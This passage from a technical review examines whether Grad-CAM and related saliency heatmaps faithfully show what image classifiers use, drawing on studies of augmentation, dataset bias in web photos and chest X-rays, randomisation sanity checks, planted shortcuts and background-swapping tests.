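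The other measures are easier to interpret. For every augmentation, the median Pearson and Spearman correlations with the baseline were below 0.5, and many heatmaps correlated negatively with the baseline's. Spearman correlations were higher on average, so the heatmaps were more alike in how they ranked regions than in the regions' relative brightness. The average absolute difference between heatmaps was similar for all seven augmentations. Despite these differences, the predicted class probabilities usually stayed close to the baseline's. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiment, too, networks with similar predictions had rather different heatmaps.

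However, these results don't show that augmentation caused the differences, because the study didn't compare heatmaps from models that differed only in their random seed. It could have done so with its three models for each augmentation. If two CutMix models with different seeds also had a median correlation below 0.5, CutMix would explain little of the low correlation with the baseline model.

The amount of training differed too. Each augmented dataset had 90,000 images, made up of the 45,000 original training images and one altered copy of each. All the models trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32, so the augmented models could receive about 84,000 updates and the baseline about 42,000. All seven augmentations improved accuracy, and heatmaps can change with accuracy and training time. A baseline trained on two unaltered copies of each image would control for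 the difference in training.

Dorneles and colleagues also looked for families of augmentations with similar effects. For each measure, they checked whether pairs of augmented models differed most from the baseline on the same test images. CutMix, affine transformation and colour jitter seemed to form one group, and blur and elastic distortion another. The pairing of blur and CutMix was among the four most weakly correlated on all eight measures, one of which compared the models' predictions.

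These groups are tentative because the correlations hardly differed. For the average absolute difference, they ranged only from 0.58 to 0.67, and counting how often a pair ranks near the top or bottom hides how small that range is. Three of the measures are overlap rates, so they capture some of the same information. Every comparison also used the same baseline model, so an image with an unusual baseline heatmap would look different under all seven augmentations, which alone produces a positive correlation. Dorneles and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty distinguishing individual augmentations with their method.

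### What classifiers use to name a dataset

A classifier trained to name the dataset an image came from, such as Liu and He's, can suggest what differs between two training sets. Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a group of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four, at 63% to 72%, are exactly those that include both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4% on YFCC, CC and DataComp. As a control, Liu and He randomly divided a single dataset into several pretend datasets. With enough images, the network could no longer learn to tell them apart, so its success with real datasets depends on real differences between them.

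Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated what those differences are. They trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the same three datasets, reaching 82.0% accuracy, and drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for a few images. The heatmaps highlighted recognisable objects, such as a herd of elephants, a table and chair, and a pen. Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that the network might use objects to identify the dataset.

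They also removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new network on each altered version. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| What the images still contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, without colour | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, without colour | 70.4% |
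| The type of object or surface at each pixel | 69.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The original pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The results in the table are less clear-cut than the heatmaps. Zeng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier using only which ImageNet objects were present, and it was 52.0% accurate. Object identity therefore helps, but a network can do much better without it. When they cut the images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled them, which breaks up most objects, accuracy stayed close to 82%. Fine detail in greyscale gives 79.2%, so colour isn't needed. Average colour alone is still informative, though, mainly because YFCC images tend to be darker.

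A heatmap that highlights an elephant doesn't show whether the network is responding to the animal's shape, its skin texture, or the sharpness of the most detailed part of the photograph. It also can't show a response to darkness, because darkness affects the whole image.

Each accuracy comes from a new network trained on altered images, so it shows which information is sufficient to identify an image's dataset, but not which information the original network used. Several cues can each be sufficient, so the percentages can't be added up or read as shares of the original accuracy.

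Researchers also disagree about the role of image resolution. Zeng and colleagues passed the images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, to suppress traces of file compression and resizing. Accuracy only fell to 77.4%, so they judged that low-level traces matter less than content. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute most of the performance to resolution. They found that networks of very different designs confuse the datasets in much the same way, and suspect that the networks all learned the same hidden signal. The autoencoder result doesn't rule this out, since a picture blurred by enlargement probably stays somewhat blurred after reconstruction.

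### Chest X-rays and the choice of layer

X-rays of the same part of the body look much more alike than web photographs, but networks can identify which dataset they came from even more accurately. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 front-view chest X-rays from each of four public collections: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. To remove easy clues, they stored all the images in the same format and size, and kept each patient's images in either the training data or the test data, never both. They made four versions of the images and trained three architectures on each. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 25%.

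| Version of the images | ResNet-50 F1 | Last-layer heatmaps | Heatmaps averaged over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped to the lungs, with two corners blacked out | 99.3% | Mostly on the lungs | Much the same |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0% | On the lungs and heart | Much the same |
| Map of 14 anatomical structures | 86.6% | Apparently random | Spread over several structures |
| Outlines of those structures | 88.6% | Apparently random | Spread over several structures |

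The choice of layer changed how Dack and Dai interpreted the heatmaps for the anatomical maps and outlines. From the last-layer heatmaps, they concluded that the network looked at a fairly random range of structures. When they averaged the heatmaps from all the network's layers, the highlights seemed less random, and they inferred that the network was comparing approximate organ shapes.

The averaged heatmaps may just reflect the shapes in the input images. Early layers respond to edges, and an outline image contains only edges, so an early-layer heatmap is likely to trace the organs regardless of what the network uses to decide. Comparing these heatmaps with averaged heatmaps from an untrained network would be a good check.

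The agreement between layers for the other two versions is not very informative either. One version is cropped tightly around the lungs and the other shows only the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels, so a heatmap could hardly highlight anything else. Dack and Dai took the highlights as a sign that brightness and texture matter, but a highlight over the lungs would look the same if the network used their shape.

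The experiments that changed the images provide better evidence. When the cropped images were cut into patches and shuffled, which destroys the anatomy, the F1 score was still 97.8%. When all the pixels were shuffled, it was 62.5%, so the distribution of brightness values alone separates the collections to a considerable extent. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels reduced the F1 score only to 93.7%, so the network can't have needed very fine detail.

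Outlines alone gave an F1 score of 88.6%, so Dack and Dai go too far in concluding that anatomical structure is "largely irrelevant" to the bias. They also found a likely reason for that score, which is that the average size of the organs differs between datasets. On average, the left lung fills 16.8% of the image in PadChest and 12.2% in CheXpert, while the background fills 30% and 40%. Size is hard to show in a heatmap because the evidence is the area of the whole lung rather than any particular part of it.

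Because a network can identify which hospital collection an image came from this accurately, merging such collections to train a disease classifier is risky. If one collection has more cases of a disease than another, the classifier can use signs of the source as a shortcut. Even then, the heatmap may fall on the lungs, where a radiologist would want it.

### Real and synthetic training images

Generated images can carry the biases of the photographs used to train the generator. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of the three web datasets. A classifier trained on the generated images identified their source dataset with 77.6% accuracy, close to the 82.0% for real images. When they instead gave captions of the original images to one generator for all three datasets, accuracy was 58.1%, so the choice of subject alone accounts for part of the bias.

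An older study, *Rapid Training Data Creation by Synthesizing Medical Images for Classification and Localization* (Kushwaha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), compared models trained on real and synthetic images using the same real test images. The task was to identify which of five things a microscope image of a urine sample contained: red blood cells, white blood cells, yeast, crystals or bacteria. The researchers made the synthetic images by cutting these objects out of real images and pasting random combinations onto a blank background. They included some irrelevant debris so that the network would learn to ignore it.

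| Object | F1 when trained on real images | F1 when trained on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| White blood cells | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Yeast | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Crystals | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Bacteria | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The two models had similar scores, but their CAM heatmaps differed. In the examples shown, the highlights from the model trained on real images missed the red blood cells, while those from the other model fell on them. Kushwaha and colleagues attribute this to objects occurring together in real samples. A network that only learns whether an image contains red blood cells can use anything that tends to appear alongside them. The other model was trained on random combinations of objects on a blank background, which remove most of those clues.

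The explanation is plausible, and the result is a good example of a difference that accuracy would not reveal. But the evidence is weak, because Kushwaha and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and describe only one model of each kind. The labels also differed, since experts labelled each real image as a whole, while the synthetic images inherited labels from the objects pasted into them. If experts missed some red blood cells in crowded images, the model trained on real images also learned from worse labels. Measuring the share of each heatmap near the marked cells, over several training runs, would be more convincing.

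Recent studies more often train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. This is another form of dataset naming and has the same problem with clues that have no location. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that common collections for this task store real images as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files, so a classifier can succeed by learning a clue as basic as the traces of JPEG compression. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a classifier of real and generated faces. It treats the heatmaps as a diagnostic aid and warns that they are not causal explanations.

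Some studies measure the heatmaps instead of only displaying them. *PanoDiff-SR* (2025) trained a vision transformer to distinguish real dental X-rays from generated ones, then measured its attention on 1,449 held-out images of each kind. It used attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, rather than Grad-CAM. The maps were more spread out for generated X-rays, with an average entropy of 6.100 nats compared with 6.044 for real ones. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to $e^H$ equally weighted patches, so these averages correspond to about 446 and 422 patches. The difference is consistent across images but small, at about 6%. Both averages come from the same model, so they don't show that training on generated X-rays would change what a model attends to.

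The overall strength of a saliency map may be as informative as the location of the regions it highlights. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) describes classifiers that each learned to separate real images from the output of one generator. Their maps were made with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The total strength of these maps carried information about the quality of the generator's images that accuracy did not, but only when the classifier was specialised to that generator. Normalising a Grad-CAM heatmap by its maximum would discard this kind of information about strength.

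A model trained on generated images may still work on real ones, even if a classifier can tell the two apart. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that networks easily separate real images from those of four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The two kinds of image are so distinct that a classifier trained with deliberately wrong labels for the real images learned to label generated images correctly and real ones wrongly. But among ordinary models trained only on generated images, those with lower error on generated test images also tended to have lower error on real ones.

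Using generated images as *test* images requires more care. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet had the correct label among its top three for about 83% of real cat and dog photographs but only 15% of generated ones. On the generated images, heatmaps for the predicted class would therefore mostly show evidence for wrong labels, and they could differ from the heatmaps on real photographs for that reason alone.

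## Testing whether the heatmap shows what the classifier uses

### Comparing heatmaps with occlusion maps

Heatmaps can show what two classifiers use only if the heatmaps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what changes each classifier's output. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by comparing heatmaps with occlusion maps, which show how much the class score changes when each patch of the image is covered in turn. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods.

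A correlation of 0.254 is low. Grad-CAM's ranking of the regions accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the occlusion ranking (0.254² ≈ 0.06). Grad-CAM's lead over CAM is also hard to interpret. The two methods give the same heatmap on any network that CAM works on, so the two figures probably come from different networks.

The low correlation may not be entirely due to errors in the heatmaps. Rank correlation suits Grad-CAM poorly because so many cells are at or near zero. Occlusion maps can also be misleading. If a photograph shows two wheels of a car, covering one may hardly change the score, even if the classifier relies on wheels, because the other is still visible. The covering patch also adds edges that weren't in the photograph. The test therefore gives weak support for Grad-CAM, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from errors in Grad-CAM.

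Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation in the test, at 0.261. It multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap by a detailed map from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient calculation that discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM did badly in a later kind of test.

### Randomising the network

If a map stays the same after the network's learned weights are destroyed, it can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

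The first test replaces the weights with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each step, the program recomputes the map and compares it with the original. The test took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

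Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a trained network and a random one. Yet Guided Grad-CAM had agreed best with the occlusion maps, so a method can match occlusion maps relatively well while depending very little on what the network has learned.

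Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its heatmaps changed as the weights became random, and broke into more patches when the network had trained on shuffled labels. But in the SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM was at the top of the similarity scale, next to the two methods that failed. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, cite the same experiments as evidence that Grad-CAM heatmaps stay similar after full randomisation, "as though the DNN itself is irrelevant".

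The way SSIM works probably explains much of this conflict. Adebayo and colleagues computed it in windows of 5 × 5 pixels. Each of the 8 × 8 cells in Inception v3's last feature maps covers a block about 37 pixels wide, so the enlarged heatmap is nearly flat inside such a small window. Dark areas that both heatmaps share therefore push SSIM towards 1. As a reference for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues used random noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel and scored almost zero. Heatmaps of different images are a better reference for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM passed by that standard in the X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, where the heatmaps before and after full randomisation were no more alike than those of different patients.

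*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the first test, which randomises the network's weights, as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Passing it does not show that a map is meaningful, because a method that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, since new weights would give new dots. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights. It also suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could therefore change after randomisation simply because it has become noisier.

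For a comparison across datasets, passing the test means that a change in the training data can show up in the heatmaps, though they may not show it correctly.

### Can the task mislead the test?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make a method fail unfairly. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each picture, so a trained network's map should highlight it and a random network's map may do so too. The two maps then match even if the method depends closely on the network. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they may cause the same problem.

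In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images appear in the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training as an average over several tasks. Let $E(x; M)$ be the map that a method gives for image $x$ and network $M$, let $M_t$ be a network trained on task $t$, and let $M_0$ be a random network. The effect is

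$$\sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M_0)\big),$$

where $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability of task $t$ given the image. The original test is the special case that includes only the usual task for each dataset.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. Its guided backpropagation maps now clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In the examples shown, its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while those of a random network and a pretrained one highlighted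 both.

Guided backpropagation is therefore sometimes sensitive to the network. But this doesn't make it useful for comparing two car classifiers on photographs of single, centred cars, because its maps of those photographs may look the same for almost any network. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, which had already been judged to pass. They warn that the revised condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

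Their argument also applies to Grad-CAM comparisons. If two models' heatmaps match on photographs with only one object, the models may recognise it in the same way, or the photographs may contain little else to highlight. Agreement is more informative when the test images contain several objects.

### Planted shortcuts

A more demanding test is to train a classifier to use a known shortcut, then check whether its maps reveal that shortcut. Adebayo (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault in models and their training data. The methods tested could diagnose reliance on a planted background but couldn't conclusively identify mislabelled training images.

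The maps didn't help participants identify defective models, and they relied mainly on the models' predictions. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They showed 54 crowd workers maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers' average rating was 1.27 in favour of VGG-16 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

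The two results are compatible. A slightly less accurate network is different from one that has learned a shortcut, and people may prefer tidy maps regardless of why they are tidy. The crowd workers also saw only the two kinds of map that failed the randomisation test, so they may have been responding to a difference between the architectures that would have been visible even in untrained networks.

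A researcher often doesn't know which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations could reveal artefacts to someone who didn't know about them. The artefacts were planted in partly synthetic datasets, and the team confirmed that the models relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is a serious limitation for comparisons between datasets, which often differ in sharpness and resolution.

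They also found false alarms, in which attribution maps indicated a shortcut that the model didn't use. For instance, a heatmap may highlight a watermark even if the model doesn't use it. A researcher who already suspects the watermark is likely to accept such a map as confirmation.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically than the study it responds to, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare the explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with those of models that haven't. This makes detection easier, because a difference between the two sets of maps is a clue even if nobody knows where to look. A comparison across datasets has a similar advantage, but usually neither model is known to be free of shortcuts.

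### A marker in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model under Birchfield's direction, tests Grad-CAM with a planted marker. Two networks were trained to distinguish cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using 300 training images per class. One trained on the original images, and the other trained on the same images with a white 5 × 5 pixel square added to the top-left corner of every automobile.

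The table shows how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the marker's square. The saliency map here is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. The square covers 2.4% of the image, so a random point would rarely land there.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Saliency peak in the square | Grad-CAM peak in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
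| Trained with markers | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM worked well on marked images. Its peak was always on the marker for the network that used the marker, and never for the other network. Removing the marker lowered the second network's accuracy by 35 percentage points, which confirms that this network used the marker as a shortcut.

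On clean images, Grad-CAM's peak was in the same corner 92% of the time, although the marker square was not there. Birchfield counts this as a success because he thinks the network still depends on that corner, and Grad-CAM shows the dependence even without the marker. The empty corner may well affect the output, since a missing marker could make the network more likely to answer "cat". If it labelled cats as accurately as it did when markers were present, an overall accuracy of 63% would mean that it recognised only about 28% of the unmarked automobiles.

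The same result can also be read as an error. A clean photograph has no marker, so a heatmap for "automobile" that peaks in the corner highlights evidence that isn't there. The peak could be a fixed response to the corner itself. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, but programs usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, which makes a corner look different from the interior. A filter that learned to detect a white square in a corner may respond weakly to any corner. Rescaling the heatmap then turns this weak response into a bright peak if the rest is even weaker.

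Both readings could be correct, because the heatmap may show a general tendency of the network but explain a particular prediction poorly. It would help to compare the raw heatmap values in the corner between clean and marked images. If they were far lower on the clean images, the 92% would mostly result from rescaling.

The experiment was also easier than a real comparison, because it used one network of each kind and Birchfield knew exactly where to look. A researcher who doesn't know can still plot where the heatmap peaks in many images. If the peaks cluster in one place whatever the photographs show, that is a reason to check for a shortcut, although the wafer classifier described earlier had a similar fixed highlight without any planted marker.

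### Highlights in regions the network can't see

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network whose output can't depend on the bottom of the image and found that Grad-CAM highlighted the bottom anyway. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a channel that is useful in the top half of the image also brightens the heatmap in the bottom half, even when the later layers don't use it there.

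The network was similar to VGG-16, and its last feature maps had 14 × 14 cells. Taimeskhanov and colleagues permanently set all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer to zero. The top five rows still depended on a large area of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. After training on ImageNet, the network's accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

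They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures. The first set combined two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one in the visible part and the other in the unseen strip. The second contained generated pictures of one animal on top of another. If $a_i$ is the value of the enlarged heatmap at pixel $i$, the amount of highlighting in the unseen strip is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{unseen}} a_i^2}{\sum_{i} a_i^2}}.$$

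A faithful map would score 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score 0.49, the square root of the strip's share of the image.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM's 0.227 means that the unseen strip held about 5% of the heatmap's sum of squares. This is much less than in a uniform map, but enough for some pictures to have a visible highlight on an animal that the network couldn't see. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients but produce the same error, which supports the explanation that using one weight per channel causes the problem.

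Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for an untrained network with one convolutional layer, followed by pooling and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With random weights, the weighted sum in a cell can be positive or negative. The ReLU removes the negative sums, so the average heatmap value is positive wherever there is something in the picture, including the half that the network ignores. With more than 20 filters, the expected value in a cell is at least

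$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\, \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert_2.$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h \times w$ the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ their size after pooling, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the random weights. The last factor, $\lVert m \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch that the cell covers, so brighter patches have a higher bound. The experiment matters because the proof doesn't cover trained networks.

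The result doesn't apply to the last feature maps of an ordinary ResNet. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their simplified network by noting that a single linear layer has been the usual choice since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each feature map before the linear layer, so that layer can't ignore one part of the grid while using another. With VGG-16, the error could distort a comparison between networks trained on different datasets. For example, if every image in one dataset has an irrelevant caption at the bottom, the network trained on it might learn to ignore the caption. Grad-CAM could still highlight that area, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the caption mattered.

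HiResCAM avoids the error but makes the opposite one. It gives zero to every cell that the later layers ignore, which leaves the bottom 61% of the enlarged heatmap blank. Only 24% of the image was hidden from the classifier. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, could still affect the prediction through cells higher up.

### When a heatmap misses the disease

Radiologists' outlines of disease on X-rays seem to offer a reference for judging heatmaps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, with such outlines and with the performance of human experts. Grad-CAM generally located the diseases better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was largest for diseases that were small or had complex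 shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident.

A heatmap may match the outline poorly because the classifier used the diseased area but the heatmap highlighted another area, or because the classifier used something else and the heatmap showed this correctly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case. Suppose every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the classifier learns to look for the cross. A heatmap highlighting the cross would be right about the classifier, but a doctor would probably call it bad, and a score based on the tumour's outline would be zero.

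Saporta and colleagues' results suggest that both causes matter. Small and complicated shapes are difficult to outline with any coarse heatmap, even if the classifier uses exactly the right pixels. The link between localisation and confidence is consistent with a problem in the model, since a classifier that hasn't detected a disease may not be relying on the region that contains it. This evidence is indirect, because difficult cases could lower both confidence and localisation. The X-ray study by Arun and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

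When a heatmap highlights an area far from the disease, the classifier's architecture can help narrow down the cause. In an ordinary ResNet, the last-layer heatmap shows exact positive contributions to the class score, so the highlight probably comes from the model rather than from an error in the heatmap, although a heatmap cell can also respond to disease elsewhere in the image. In VGG-16, the heatmap could easily be wrong. The most direct check is to alter the diseased area and measure how much the model's output changes.

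If someone compares two hospitals' classifiers and finds that one's heatmaps overlap little with the disease, they have reason to investigate that classifier further, but not enough evidence to conclude that it ignores the disease.

### Synthetic images with a known answer

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building images in which only one region can predict the class. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The colour, size, angle and position of each shape were random, and all six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so a classifier couldn't use the background to predict the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, so they must have used the shapes.

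Domeniconi and colleagues mainly wanted to test the measures researchers use when no correct answer is available. Like Oh and Noh's test described earlier, the popular measure Average Drop multiplies an image by its heatmap and counts a small fall in confidence as a good result. They tried a useless map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this map scored about as well as real heatmaps because it only dims the picture and hides nothing.

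A measure called ROAD gave the useless map a low score. ROAD removes the most highlighted pixels first in one test and the least highlighted first in another, then compares the classifier's confidence. If the map is faithful, removing the most highlighted pixels first should lower confidence much more. ROAD blends the removed areas into their surroundings to avoid creating artificial edges. The score depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so a sharply peaked map and a nearly flat one can have the same score.

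On the synthetic images, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the true quality of the maps, and a new measure, ARCC, had the strongest. ARCC combines ROAD with how compact a map is and how little it changes when the map is used to mask the image. On FunnyBirds, another synthetic dataset, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again did worst.

This benchmark treats the whole shape as the correct answer, which is stricter than the design justifies. The backgrounds can't identify the class, but a classifier might recognise a triangle from one corner, or an empty circle from a short piece of its outline. A faithful map would then highlight only that part and score lower. Domeniconi and colleagues' high accuracy figures rule out reliance on the background, but they don't show which part of the shape the classifier used.

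A heatmap method that succeeds on synthetic images may still fail on photographs. In a photograph, a classifier can combine an object with its surroundings, and annotators can't know in advance how much of each it uses. Synthetic tests are best for rejecting methods, because a method that fails when only one answer is possible is unlikely to be reliable when there are many.

### Same place, different feature

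Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence is, which may not identify the feature. Tjoa and Guan's dataset illustrates this with simple drawings of cells, and has separate masks for a cell's location and for the part that distinguishes its class. Three of the ten classes are rectangular cells that differ only in border colour, while other classes are circular.

A classifier trained to distinguish a rectangular class with red borders from circular cells with red borders has to use the border's shape. A second classifier, trained to distinguish the same class from rectangular cells with blue borders, has to use the border's colour. Both can produce the same heatmap, with a bright ring around the cell. Painting the border blue should change the second classifier's answer but not the first's. No measure of similarity could reveal this difference from the original heatmaps,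 because they would be identical.

Heatmaps from two classifiers that identify nurses in photographs may both highlight the upper body, even though one classifier uses the short sleeves and the other uses the blue uniform. In a hospital where nurses wear white, the second could fail while the first still works. A researcher who saw matching heatmaps couldn't explain the difference in accuracy, and might wrongly conclude that the classifiers had learned the same thing.

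The opposite error is also possible, because two models can use the same feature but have different heatmaps. Suppose two car classifiers both rely on the roundness of wheels, and a photograph shows a front and a rear wheel. The front wheel has a value of 5 and the rear wheel 4 in the first model's heatmap, and these values are swapped in the second's. If a program keeps only cells with at least 90% of each heatmap's maximum, the two masks contain different wheels and their IoU is 0. Yet the total evidence from the wheels is 9 in both models, and hiding both wheels would remove all of it.

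Heatmaps can also differ because networks record the same feature in different cells. Each cell draws on a wide area of the image, so one network may respond to a wheel in the cell that covers it, and another network in the cell above that one. Their heatmaps would then peak in different cells, although both networks detected the same pixels. Even two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every image can have different heatmaps, as Oh and Noh's example shows. People can also deliberately change a model's heatmaps without changing its predictions.

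Whether two heatmaps match is therefore weak evidence of whether the models use the same feature. In the cell example, painting the border blue distinguishes the two classifiers because it changes the border's colour but does not change its shape or location.

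## Checking a finding by changing the images

If heatmaps suggest that one car classifier relies on the road and another on the car, a researcher can change the road and measure how each classifier's output changes. But most edited images look unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier may react to the editing itself rather than to the loss of the original road. The test therefore needs a control image with a similar edit that leaves the road intact.

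### Masking or swapping the background

The simplest edit is to paint everything outside the object mask one colour. If one classifier's accuracy then falls much further than another's, it probably relied more on backgrounds. But an object on solid black looks unlike most photographs, which makes the result harder to interpret. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues show a photograph that a ResNet-50 correctly labelled "insect" until they blacked out the background. The network may have needed the background, or the black may have counted as evidence for something else. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three fills as controls: black, white and a random pattern in which coarse detail is stronger than fine detail, as in natural photographs. If two models differ with all three fills, the difference is less likely to come from the fill.

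Pasting the object onto another photograph's background gives a more natural picture. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, which contains ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, insects and vehicles. The Mixed-Same version takes each object's new background from a photograph of the same class, while Mixed-Rand takes it from a random class. Both versions contain cut-and-pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them (the BG-gap) mostly reflects whether the background fits the object.

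They also compared training sets. One ResNet-50 had trained on the whole of ImageNet, and another only on ImageNet photographs of the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| BG-gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only (guessing gives 11.1%) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

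Comparing the original photographs with Mixed-Rand would give falls of 19.9 and 20.7 points, so the two networks would seem to depend about equally on backgrounds. With Mixed-Same as the control, the second network's dependence is more than twice the first's. Wide-ResNet-50x2, the other architecture trained on both sets, had gaps of 8.7 and 12.6 points. The control isn't perfect, because the background from one dog photograph may not suit another dog, so part of the fall between the original photographs and Mixed-Same could also be reliance on context. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the number of classes or images explained the difference between the training sets, and found no evidence for either.

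Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A search like this produces a different test set for every network, so it can't be used to compare networks. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, avoids this problem by fixing the backgrounds in advance. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves. Li used one half to find the hardest way to pair objects with backgrounds, then tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs. Average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one.

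Much of this fall came from images of aeroplanes against buildings and lorries against the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. The result of a background test therefore depends heavily on which objects and backgrounds it includes, so two models should be compared on the same edited images, with results broken down by class.

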